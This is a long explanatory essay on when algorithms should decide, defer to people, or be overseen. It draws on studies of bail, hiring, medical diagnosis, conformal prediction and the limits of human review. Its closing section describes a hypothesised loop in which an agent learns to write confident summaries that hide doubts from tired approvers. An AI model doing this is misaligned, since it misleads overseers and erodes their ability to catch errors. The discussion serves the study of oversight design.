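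Some of the people the algorithm would release were in jail, so the 15% is an estimate. The researchers again relied on near-random assignment. For example, if judges who released 80% of low-scoring defendants saw misconduct in 13% of those released, and judges who released 90% saw it in 14%, extending the line gives 15% for a judge who released all of them. The real results barely changed when the researchers drew the line in other ways. But without the near-random assignment, the data would have been consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

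On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. Nine judges in ten did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing at random when to overrule it.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They had about as many years of experience as their colleagues and overruled it about as often, for defendants whose files looked similar. They seem to have made better use of information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

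A court that had to choose one rule for all its judges would reduce misconduct by making the algorithm's ranking binding. But it would also lose the benefit of what its best judges know, and it can't identify those judges without recording and analysing how each judge's exceptions to the ranking turn out.

### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, found a similar pattern at 15 companies that hire for low-skilled service jobs such as data entry or call-centre work. The companies introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they wanted. The main measure of success was how long new workers stayed, because half left within about 99 days and the companies had paid for several weeks of their training.

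Workers hired after the test arrived stayed about 25% longer. The study then compared the results of managers who departed from the test with those of managers who followed it. For each hire, it counted one exception for every better-scoring applicant left without a job, then divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible. If three greens and two lower-scoring yellows apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one green and one yellow, there are two exceptions, because two greens were passed over for the yellow. Hiring both yellows would have produced six, so the exception rate is 2/6, or 33%. The average rate was 22%.

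Managers with higher exception rates hired people who left sooner. An increase of one standard deviation in the rate was associated with job stays about 6% shorter, even among managers at the same location with similar applicants.

Selective labels are a problem here too, since nobody knows how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. But managers sometimes hired applicants they had passed over in an earlier month. Green applicants who had to wait stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. They also stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, though that estimate is too noisy to be strong evidence.

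The data didn't include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases in which the green-rated applicants had turned the job down. The result held up when the researchers looked only at groups with enough green-rated applicants to fill every vacancy. They also warn that managers' own knowledge may be more useful in skilled jobs or jobs that involve teamwork. The study gives good reason to limit exceptions, but it didn't test hiring without a manager. A manager still made the hire at all 15 companies, so the 25% gain came from people using a test.

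### Doctors, and patients who would otherwise wait

The evidence on doctors' discretion is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in which most of the doctors' departures from treatment guidelines had no measurable justification. But in another study they cite, doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication, perhaps because they knew better. The few studies that compare simple diagnostic rules with doctors' judgement rarely find the rule better. Often the rule or the doctors miss fewer illnesses only because they send more healthy people for tests.

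Language models have strengthened the argument because they can work from a written case history instead of a short list of scores. In a *New York Times* essay in February 2025, the computer scientist Pranav Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued that AI systems working alone outperform doctors who use them on some tasks, and that these systems should do some of the work independently. They based this partly on trials of physicians using language models.

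Supporters also argue that requiring a doctor's review limits how many people can get care. Suppose 10,000 people with diabetes need an eye check each year, 500 of them have a disease that threatens their sight, and the region's only specialist can review 4,000 sets of photographs. The check catches 95% of cases with the specialist's review and 92% with software alone. If every result needs review, about 200 of the 500 get checked and 190 get a diagnosis. If the software works alone, all 500 get checked and 460 get a diagnosis, more than twice as many, even though the software is less accurate.

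This argument requires the system to do better than what patients would otherwise get, which may be a long wait or nothing, but not better than a doctor. Someone still has to treat the people it finds. If the software also raises a false alarm for 5% of the 9,500 healthy people, the specialist has 935 patients to see, which is manageable here but might not be with a higher false-alarm rate. The argument also assumes that training more reviewers can't fix the shortage. It doesn't apply to an insurer that wants software to refuse treatment, because refusing people faster doesn't improve access to care.

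### From a better prediction to a better decision

A system can predict an outcome better than anyone, even when it is the wrong outcome to predict. Bail algorithms learn from records of arrests and missed court dates, but courts want to prevent crime and flight. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* describes a model that learns from convictions instead, so that it doesn't count people whom the police arrested wrongly. But it also leaves out crimes that never led to a conviction. More data of either kind won't settle which error is worse, so someone has to decide.

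The hiring test shows the same gap. Greens stayed longer than yellows, and yellows longer than reds, but all three groups produced about the same output per hour. The test predicted well who would stay, which is what these companies mainly wanted. A company that cared more about speed would have had little reason to follow it, though the managers who overruled it didn't find faster workers either.

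Dawes met a version of this objection from people who thought grades and diagnoses too short-term to matter. He replied that the distant future is harder for everyone to predict, and that in 25 years critics had failed to find a long-term goal on which experts did better. That is a fair answer about who predicts better, but it leaves open whether the outcome an organisation happens to record is the one it should pursue.

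Bail is an unusually simple case because the law in the city Angelova and colleagues studied allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. The judges did no better when the researchers counted only missed court dates, or only new violent crimes. In sentencing, a judge may also weigh punishment or the chance of reform. *Judging facts, judging norms* notes that courts already use predictions of reoffending in sentencing, although a sentence also depends on what a person deserves.

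A second doubt concerns the rule that both sides must have the same information. This fairly tests how well people combine facts, but it excludes whatever they might have learned by talking to the patient, including rare but decisive facts such as a broken leg. The objection is reasonable for the older studies but weaker for the bail and hiring studies, in which judges and managers could use everything they knew and most still did worse.

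The difference between collecting facts and drawing a conclusion from them also matters for language models that diagnose from written cases. By the time a case is on paper, somebody has examined the patient, asked the right questions and left out what didn't matter. According to Dawes, people do this part of the work well. A model that outperforms doctors on written cases has shown that it can draw the conclusion, but an agent working alone would also have to collect the facts.

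Even a perfect prediction leaves something to decide. Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm could be used to reduce crime or to jail fewer people, but its risk scores can't determine which to choose. Dawes describes a dispute in Denver over which bullets the police should use, in which each side had argued for its favourite. Two researchers asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and had ballistics experts rate the available ones on stopping an attacker, injuring the person hit and endangering bystanders. Once people had agreed on what to count, the arithmetic was easy. With the three criteria weighted equally, the ratings pointed to a bullet that was better than the existing one on all three, and the city council adopted it.

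Supporters of automation can accept all of this. They think people should choose the goal and the trade-offs in advance, then stay out of individual cases. That takes some discipline, because a formula with a better overall record will still make mistakes that any person would have caught. Dawes recalls a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor that dropped a formula for telling neurosis from psychosis because it made obvious errors, although no clinician had ever outperformed it.

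## The case for sending only some cases to a person

The veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor could have kept its formula for most patients and sent the doubtful ones to a clinician, instead of dropping the formula. This is deferral, in which a system passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. (Companies that sell such systems often call it escalation.) People who favour deferral say that the better choice between human and automated decisions may differ from case to case, so there is no need to choose one for a whole job. But the system needs a rule for which cases to pass on.

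### Act, ask or do nothing

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) worked out such a rule for LookOut, an email assistant developed at Microsoft. LookOut read each message a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing.

Horvitz's rule is to take whichever option has the highest expected utility, meaning the value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Suppose at first that the assistant can't ask. Let *B* be the benefit of acting when the user wants it to, and *L* the loss from acting when the user doesn't, each compared with doing nothing. If the user wants the action with probability *p*, acting is better when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*. The two are equal at a threshold of

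*p*\* = *L* / (*L* + *B*)

In the warehouse, an unnecessary order costs €20 and a missed one costs €400. An agent that can't ask should therefore order whenever the probability that the buyer needs the product is above 20/420, or about 5%.

Suppose the agent can ask the buyer, who always knows the answer, and each question costs €5 of the buyer's time. On average, doing nothing costs €400 × *p* and ordering costs €20 × (1 − *p*). The agent should do nothing if *p* is below 1.25%, ask if it is between 1.25% and 75%, and order if it is above 75%. If each question cost more than about €19, asking would never be worth it.

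These thresholds change with the circumstances. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action is more annoying when the user is concentrating on something else, so the assistant should then be more certain before it acts. When the user is in a hurry, doing nothing is worse, so the threshold falls. LookOut's users could enter their own values for the outcomes or set the two thresholds directly.

The rule suits an email assistant because users know best what they want. But a doctor may misjudge whether a mole is cancerous, so the value of asking also depends on how often the doctor is right.

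### When to hold back an answer

A system that recognises patterns, such as printed characters, can make fewer mistakes by refusing to answer more often, but somebody then has to deal with the refusals. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, describes the best rule for balancing errors against refusals. If an error carries a loss of 1 and a refusal carries a loss of *d*, the system should answer only when its best answer has a probability of at least 1 − *d* of being right. This is because an answer with probability *q* of being right has an expected loss of 1 − *q*, which is no more than *d* when *q* is at least 1 − *d*.

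For example, if a wrong diagnosis costs €500 and a specialist's review costs €100, *d* is 0.2. Software diagnosing a disease should then answer "yes" when the probability is 80% or above, answer "no" when it is 20% or below, and send every case in between to the specialist. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same value of *d* to show that the software doesn't need an exact probability, because 88% and 96% lead to the same action. It only has to put each case on the correct side of each threshold. However, software that reports 90% confidence when it is right 70% of the time will still keep cases it should send to the specialist.

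The harm from a mistake can also differ between actions. An insurer could treat a wrongful refusal of treatment as 100 times as bad as having a doctor review the claim. Its software would then refuse a claim by itself only at 99% confidence or more. This would not satisfy the American Medical Association, since some patients would still get a refusal that no physician had reviewed. If the objection is that a person should answer for every refusal, no level of confidence is high enough. But the insurer could let the software approve claims by itself and send every refusal to a doctor.

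### Whether the person would do better

Chow's rule gives every deferral the same penalty, as if the person were equally good at every case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, drop this assumption and call the result "learning to defer". They give the example of a program that looks for melanoma and often gets the unpigmented kind wrong. Under Chow's rule, it would pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at spotting unpigmented melanoma, the program should decide, even when its confidence is low. It should defer more readily on other illnesses that the doctor knows well. They prove that the older approach is the special case in which the person's expected error is constant.

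Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the exact rule for the case where all errors are equally bad and the person's time is not counted. The system should defer if the person is at least as likely to be right as the system's best answer. For example, a system that is 70% sure should answer if the person gets 60% of such cases right, while a system that is 95% sure should defer if the person gets 98% right.

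The system estimates whether the person would be right by learning from past cases that include both the correct answer and the person's answer. Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more answer the system can give, and reward deferring in training when the person was right. Because the system learns to answer and to defer at the same time, it can concentrate on the cases the person tends to get wrong.

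They tested this on small photographs of things like cats and horses, with a simulated person whose answers they drew from real people's labels. The simulated person alone was right 95.2% of the time. With their method, the system decided 52% of the photographs by itself (a share known as its coverage) and got 99.2% of those right, which brought overall accuracy to 96.3%. A rival method, which estimated the system's confidence and the person's reliability separately, had a coverage of 79% but an overall accuracy of only 95.1%. A system with high coverage saves people work, but it may be keeping the wrong cases.

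In one of Madras and colleagues' tests, a simulated judge was less accurate overall than the model, yet the two together did better than either alone. The model had learned to defer more often on the groups of defendants for whom the judge was reliable. However, the simulated judge also knew something no real judge knows, which was whether each defendant had gone on to commit a violent crime, and this was part of what the model was trying to predict. The test shows that the method can find and use a person's strengths, but not how often real judges have such strengths.

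Deferral can also produce unfair results even when the human reviewer is fair. Mozannar and Sontag simulated the moderation of tweets and measured how much more often harmless tweets in African-American English were flagged than other harmless tweets. The gap was about 23 percentage points for the software alone and 3 points for a simulated moderator. When a rival method divided the tweets between them, the gap rose to 45 points, and Mozannar and Sontag's own method did not do significantly better. Checking whether such a system is fair therefore requires testing the software and the reviewer together.

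### A thousand cases

Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. It makes 8 of those mistakes in the 800 cases where its confidence is high, and 42 in the 200 where its confidence is low. If it passes the 200 low-confidence cases to a person, its coverage, the share of cases it decides itself, is 80%. Whether that helps depends on who the person is and what they receive.

| | System's errors | Person's errors | Total |
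|---|---|---|---|
| System decides everything | 50 | – | 50 |
| Person gets the 200 unsure cases and is 90% right | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| Person gets a random 200 cases and is 90% right | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Person gets the 200 unsure cases and is 75% right | 8 | 50 | 58 |
| Person gets the 200 unsure cases, is 90% right on the first 100 and 70% on the rest | 8 | 40 | 48 |

In the best case, deferral prevents 22 errors. At €5 each, the reviews cost €1,000, so deferral saves money if an error costs more than about €45.

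This reduction in errors depends on the system being wrong more often when it is less confident. If it weren't, the person would in effect receive a random 200 cases, and the total would rise to 60 errors, which is worse than using the system alone. The person would have to be right more than 95% of the time to improve on the system with a random sample.

The person also has to be better than the system on the cases it passes on. The system gets 79% of the unsure cases right, so a person who gets 75% of them right lowers overall accuracy. A reviewer's general record is a poor guide to this, because the cases that reach them are harder than average. A doctor who is right 95% of the time on ordinary patients may do much worse once the easy cases are removed.

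The person also needs enough time to review the cases. At three minutes each, 200 cases take ten hours. In the last row of the table, the person tires halfway through and nearly all the benefit disappears. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and Nguyen (2026) point out that existing methods assume people perform equally well all day. Their method tracks how much work the person has already done and uses fatigue curves from psychology to decide who should take the next case. In their experiments, it was more accurate than earlier methods at every level of coverage they compared.

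None of this corrects the 8 errors among the 800 confident cases, which no person sees. Checking a random 100 of those cases would find one of the errors on average. If the Ann Arbor formula was confident when it made its obvious mistakes, deferral would not have sent those cases to a person.

### A short list instead of an answer

Deferral gives each case to either the system or the person, so whichever one decides lacks the other's information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) shows how much accuracy this can lose. Suppose there are four equally common diseases. A scan narrows them down to two, and the patient's history narrows them down to a different pair, with only one disease in both. Software that sees only the scan is right half the time, and so is a doctor who knows only the history. Even a referee who always picked the right answer when either gave it would be right only 75% of the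 time. A doctor with both the scan and the history would always be right.

One way to combine them is for the software to give the doctor a short list of possible answers, called a prediction set. Conformal prediction builds these lists so that they contain the right answer a chosen share of the time, say 90%. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains the most common version, using the example of a doctor who diagnoses skin conditions from photographs.

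First, someone sets aside cases, say 99, that have known diagnoses and that the software didn't learn from. For each case, the software gives a probability to every possible diagnosis, and the case's score is 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct one. A high score therefore means that the software gave the correct diagnosis a low probability. The person then takes the 90th smallest score as a cut-off. In general, with *n* cases and a permitted error rate of α, the cut-off is the score in position (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up, counting from the smallest.

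If the cut-off is 0.85, the list for a new patient includes every diagnosis with a score of 0.85 or less, which means a probability of at least 15%. If the software gives eczema 55%, psoriasis 30%, a fungal infection 10% and melanoma 5%, the list is eczema and psoriasis. For a patient with a clearer photograph, the list might contain only one diagnosis.

The method works because the new patient is one more case of the same kind. Among 100 cases in random order, the new one's score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds even if the software's probabilities are inaccurate, provided the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference. Distribution shift breaks this condition, for instance if the clinic starts receiving photographs from a different kind of camera. Some newer versions of the method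 adjust the cut-off as results come in.

### What the 90% covers

The guarantee is an average over many patients and many possible sets of calibration cases (the 99 cases in the example), so it doesn't apply to any one list. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) mistakenly interprets an illustrative 95% list of two diseases as meaning that the patient has one of them with 95% probability. Hullman and colleagues point out that applied researchers occasionally make this kind of mistake, which resembles one that people make about confidence intervals.

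Suppose a clinic has 900 patients with common conditions and 100 with rare ones. If the lists contain the right answer for 94% of the common cases and 54% of the rare ones, they contain it for 846 + 54 = 900 of the 1,000 patients. This meets the 90% guarantee exactly, even though the lists miss the right answer for almost half of the patients with rare conditions. Designers can set a target for each group separately, but that takes more data.

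*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested conformal prediction on screening for eye disease in November 2026. With some settings, lists made from the raw probabilities contained the right answer at most 0.2% of the time, and conformal prediction brought this close to the target. It didn't change the underlying probabilities, and the paper warns that hitting the target doesn't make predictions reliable for individual patients. A list can always reach 90% by getting longer, since a list of every disease always contains the right answer.

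Small calibration sets are also a problem. The guarantee holds on average for sets of any size, and *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that this could encourage clinicians to use too few cases. A hospital has only one calibration set, so its lists may be right more or less often than the average. With a 90% target, the true rate typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points if the set has 99 cases, and by more than 6 if it has 19.

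Rare but serious errors are even harder to rule out. Even if a system makes no errors in testing, it takes 299 cases to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1%, and 59 to show that it is below 5%. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) could certify that the rate of severe errors was below 5% in two of three sets of medical images, and below 1% in none. There were too few severe cases to certify 1% even if the system had made no mistakes, partly because the researchers tested several claims at once and so needed stronger evidence for each.

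The guarantee doesn't cover an agent that acts when a list has one option and passes the case to a person when it has more. With a 90% target, about 100 lists in 1,000 will leave out the right answer. If 400 of the lists have a single option and all the failures are among them, the agent will be wrong in a quarter of the cases it decides alone. Anyone who wants to use the lists this way has to measure the error rate on single-option lists separately.

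### Tests with people

A list of options helps only if people use it well, and there is no single obvious way to do that. In one image-labelling study that Hullman and colleagues describe, some participants chose their own answer first and then checked whether it was on the list, while others considered only the listed options. Doctors in another study talked about using lists to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous, or to spot patients who should stay in hospital.

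A list also doesn't show how likely each option is, so eczema at 55% and psoriasis at 30% look the same on it. Hullman and colleagues argue that someone with no information beyond what the software has would do better with accurate probabilities than with a list, and that full automation should give the best decisions then anyway. A list therefore makes most sense when the person has information the software lacks.

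Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, tested a related idea with 1,600 people playing a wildfire-fighting game. The forest was a grid of 100 squares, and at each step the player chose one burning square to put out. An AI agent scored every burning square, and the player could choose only from those whose scores were close to the best. The researchers varied how close a score had to be, from a setting where the agent in effect made every choice to one where the player could choose any burning square.

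The agent alone played the game much better than people alone. But at the best setting, which left players a fairly narrow choice, people with the agent's help did about 30% better than people alone and 2.3% better than the agent alone. This is encouraging because the players didn't have to work out when to trust the agent. If designers find the best setting, it can't do worse on average than the person alone or the agent alone, because the range of settings includes both.

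The 2.3% gain is small, though, and some of it may be luck because it comes from the best of dozens of settings. It is unlikely to be all luck, since several other settings also beat the agent. The researchers call the task a toy game and acknowledge that the result may not carry over to real decisions. Players also couldn't choose a square that the agent had excluded. That did little harm in a game whose rules never change, but a buyer who knows about a drivers' strike may need a supplier that the agent has excluded.

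A system can also give advice only in some cases. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes a large 2023 experiment by Noti and Chen in which people estimated the risk that defendants posed before trial. After each person made a first estimate, the system showed its own score only when it predicted that the score would be more accurate than that estimate. People's estimates were better than when they always saw the score. The participants still made every estimate themselves, so the experiment supports selective advice but only indirectly supports letting a system decide the easy cases alone.

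### When both make the same mistakes

A person can't correct the system's errors if they would make the same ones. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) study how much this matters to someone who doesn't know how good the system is. For instance, a scientist can quickly get a language model's forecasts for hundreds of experiments, but has to run the experiments to find out whether the forecasts were right.

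If the scientist knew exactly how the model's forecasts related to the truth, any new information in them would help. Otherwise, the scientist needs a way to combine those forecasts with their own that is safe across the range of model quality they consider plausible. Byun and Wilder prove that one exists if the model's forecasts have at least some minimum relation to the truth and the model doesn't tend to err in the same direction as the scientist.

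If the errors do tend to go together, there is a safe way to combine the forecasts only if

γ < δ × *v*

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between the two sets of errors (covariance measures how much two quantities move together). δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the model's forecasts and the truth, and *v* is the share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is error. If δ is 0.5 and *v* is 0.4, γ must be below 0.2. For a better forecaster with a *v* of 0.1, γ must be below 0.05. So when errors overlap, the people who can safely gain from the model are mostly those who are bad at the task. Byun and Wilder see this as a move towards automation, since the model then makes up for the person's weakness.

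They then measured how far the models' errors overlapped with people's, using forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, 7,383 human forecasts of real events, and people's predictions for 43 social science experiments. The correlation between the models' errors and people's was 0.96 for the events and 0.22 for the experiments. The researchers tried several instructions meant to make the models think differently from people, such as taking a contrarian view. Only one of 12 combinations of instruction and task made the correlation negative. In that case, combining the model and human forecasts reduced the average squared error by about 6% compared with the best use of the human forecasts alone.

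OpenAI has since released stronger models, whose errors may overlap with people's more or less than GPT-5's did. Forecasting may be an especially hard test, because people and models probably rely on much of the same public information. A doctor who can examine the patient has a better chance of making different mistakes from software that sees only a photograph. An organisation can test its own reviewers by having them decide a few hundred of the system's unsure cases without seeing its answers, then comparing how often the reviewers and the system were right once the outcomes are known.

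## The case against relying on human reviewers

An organisation that tests its reviewers this way may find that they add very little, and critics of human review expect this result to be common. They also argue that naming a reviewer on every decision often protects the institution more than the person affected, because the institution can point to the reviewer when something goes wrong, even if the reviewer had no real chance of preventing it.

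*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in American government, from the White House's national policy framework to new state laws.

### What 41 policies take for granted

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require that officials be free to overrule the algorithm, and others call for "meaningful" human involvement. All of them assume that people can provide effective oversight.

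Green thinks the evidence mostly shows that human reviewers can't provide the oversight expected of them. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it enough. Another is their working conditions, as Green told the *Financial Times* that overseers have a tight schedule and many cases to review (quoted by the Ford School, where he teaches, 2025).

His second criticism is that such a policy can do harm even if everyone follows it. Officials and the public feel safer about a flawed algorithm because a person is checking it, so the algorithm stays in use. When it hurts someone, the agency and the company that sold the software can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

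Courts have accepted human review as a safeguard. Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, challenged his sentence because the judge had seen a risk score from the COMPAS software. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence in 2016, partly because judges remained free to disregard the score. In 2020 Detroit's police chief said that facial recognition software used alone would fail to solve a case at least 95% of the time, but that department policy prohibited using it that way. Both defences depend on how well people check the software's output.

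The claim that oversight policies keep bad algorithms in use is harder to test than the claim that people miss errors, because it depends on what an agency would have done if it couldn't cite human review as a safeguard. The agency might have dropped the software, or it might have used it without review.

Wilson and colleagues, who object to the "loop" vocabulary, call exploiting the reassurance of human involvement "humanwashing", after greenwashing. They point out that the law can encourage it, because some European data protection rights cover only decisions made "solely" by automated means. A company therefore has a reason to say that a person was involved and to leave the details vague.

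They suggest asking what effect the human has on the decisions, and whether anyone has evidence of it. If no effect is evident, they would call the human's involvement humanwashing. They don't measure how common the practice is, but any buyer or regulator could ask a company the same questions.

Most research on oversight is about the judge, doctor or caseworker who uses the system. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, thinks this puts the wrong person at the centre. A caseworker may use good judgement while the affected family still cannot understand, question or influence the decision.

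### Making the institution justify itself first

Green would make institutions, rather than individual reviewers, the main check on an algorithm, and would have that check happen before anyone uses it. An agency would have to explain why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. It could adopt the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved these justifications through a democratic process.

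Suppose a benefits agency wants software to flag fraudulent claims and plans to have caseworkers check every flag. Under most existing policies, it could simply add this check to its procedure. Under Green's proposal, it might first test the caseworkers on 200 flagged claims from past years, 40 of which turned out to be honest. If they cleared only 10 of the 40, the agency would have to tell the public that they had failed to clear 30 honest claimants. It could then redesign the caseworkers' job, look for better software or give up the plan.

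This would expose a weak reviewer before anyone got hurt, but caseworkers who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual, and a language-model agent may behave differently after its supplier updates the model. The proposal also covers only government, so a private insurer would need some other form of approval. Supporters of automation could add that an agency would have to justify a new algorithm but could keep its existing human process without having to justify it, even if that process made more mistakes.

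### The person who takes the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming that person protects the technology's reputation.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona with her bicycle. Uber's software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian. The modified Volvo's built-in automatic braking would probably have stopped the car in time, but Uber's set-up disabled it whenever Uber's own software was driving. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The driver was looking down shortly before the crash, and police said she had been streaming a television show. Within days the local police chief said Uber was probably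 not at fault and that he might seek charges against the driver. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment.

Elish accepts that operators make real mistakes, but she objects to treating those mistakes as the whole explanation, because somebody else designed the job. It requires a person to do nothing for hours and then react within seconds, which people are known to be bad at.

Pilots are in a similar position. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot switched off, and one of the pilots raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The plane crashed into the Atlantic less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbus planes, where they watched the controls more than they used them. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them,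 though not yet on that plane. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Elish credits autopilots with making flying much safer and is not arguing against them.

The operator doesn't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 to give several patients massive overdoses, and both press and lawsuits focused on the machine and its manufacturer. Elish suggests this was because the technicians couldn't see that anything was wrong, and because investigators had already found the fault when the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose. Her cases show that misplaced blame happens, but she chose them to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often it does. They also concern public opinion more than legal liability.

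The idea of a moral crumple zone also applies to desk jobs. A doctor who has to sign 300 insurance refusals in an eight-hour day has about a minute and a half for each. The American Medical Association wants a physician to review such refusals, but without a limit on the number of cases, that physician could end up taking the blame for errors they had little time to catch.

### An experiment on feeling responsible

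Whether reviewers feel responsible matters as well as whether others blame them, because people who don't feel responsible may check less carefully. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how a support system that narrows a person's choices affects how responsible they feel.

In the experiment, 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone in ten short videos. In each one, the drone got into trouble, for example because of bad weather, and the screen showed six possible actions. Participants had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. One group could select any of the six. For the other groups, a simulated AI system had greyed out the options it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. The right action was always available in the first nine videos, but in the last, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible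 for the crash of the drone" on a scale from 1 to 7.

People who could select only one action felt less responsible than people in any other group. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among those with two, four or six actions. The one-action group also chose correctly more often in the first nine videos, as expected, since the only action available was the correct one. Reducing the options from six to four or two did not significantly improve accuracy.

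This is a problem for anyone who wants oversight to provide both safety and responsibility. The AI system improved results only when it left people nothing to decide, and they then felt less responsible for the outcome. Participants could still reject the single option, but doing so couldn't save the drone. The researchers call this a pseudo-choice and warn designers against offering one to make oversight look real. In all four groups, participants rejected every option in less than 2% of decisions.

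Ratings of the developer's responsibility were about the same in every group. It is less clear whether the AI system's ratings were too, because the paper's summary says they were, but its detailed results show a difference between the group with one option and the group with six.

The participants were not trained operators, and no real drone could crash. The study also measured how responsible people felt, not how responsible they were or how carefully they would check a real system. Even so, many approval screens offer little more than an "approve" button and a way to cause delay, and the result suggests that people who use them may not feel that the decision is theirs.

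### Why watching can be harder than doing

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described the underlying problem in chemical plants and aircraft. Designers often regarded the human operator as unreliable and automated as much as they could. That left the operator doing whatever the designers couldn't work out how to automate, and monitoring the rest.

Skills fade without practice, so operators who only watch an automated system get worse at running the process themselves. An experienced operator can bring a chemical process to a new temperature with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After months of watching a computer do it, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. But operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than routine operation.

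Human reviewers lose track of what is going on. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly has to take over has no time for that and must act on very little information.

Experiments have shown that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can help, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made operators write down the readings to keep them alert, but people can copy numbers without taking them in.

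If a company installs a computer because human judgement isn't good enough for a task, it can't expect a human, however attentive, to judge whether the computer's decisions are right. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

Not all of this applies to decision-support agents. A buyer who approves purchase orders one at a time is more active than someone watching a dial, so the half-hour limit may not hold. The loss of skill seems more relevant. Under deferral, a doctor sees only the cases that are difficult for the software, and may get worse at them for lack of practice on ordinary ones. Bainbridge recommended letting operators run the process by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice.

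### How overseeing agents may wear people down

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to language-model agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person using an agent wants to get a job done, but must also authorise its actions, check its facts and foresee what could go wrong. The agent produces plans, messages and tool results faster than anyone can read them. After enough requests for permission, people stop paying attention to what they are approving. They also do less of the work themselves, so they gradually lose the knowledge needed to spot a mistake.

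The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Suppose the warehouse agent's developer treats each approval as a success and trains the agent to get more of them. A tired buyer approves orders with short, confident summaries and questions those whose summaries list doubts. The agent would then learn to write confident summaries, even if nobody intended it to, and bad orders would become harder to catch. The loop is a plausible risk, but the paper doesn't show that it has occurred in a deployed system.

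The evidence cited to show that agents wear down people's skills is only suggestive so far. It includes programmers' accounts of how tedious reviewing is and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays. Experiments that directly measure automation bias and lost skill provide a better test.

Among the remedies they propose, these four would change the reviewer's job most:

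- The reviewer records their own view before seeing the agent's. The warehouse buyer would write down a quantity and a supplier, and only then look at the proposed order. This keeps the agent's answer from influencing the buyer's, though it also takes up much of the time the agent was meant to save.
- The organisation plants known errors in the agent's output and counts how many the reviewer catches. A reviewer who misses too many gets a break or retraining.
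- Reviewers rotate between tasks, or between doing the same task with the agent and without it, so that they stay alert and keep their skills.
- The person who approves an action is not someone who benefits from it. A salesperson whose bonus depends on having stock, for instance, should not approve the purchase orders.

Planted errors are the most useful of these for measuring how well a reviewer catches errors. However, Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers that some errors are planted might reduce this problem. The measurement is also imprecise when few errors are planted. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Real errors may also be harder to spot than planted ones.

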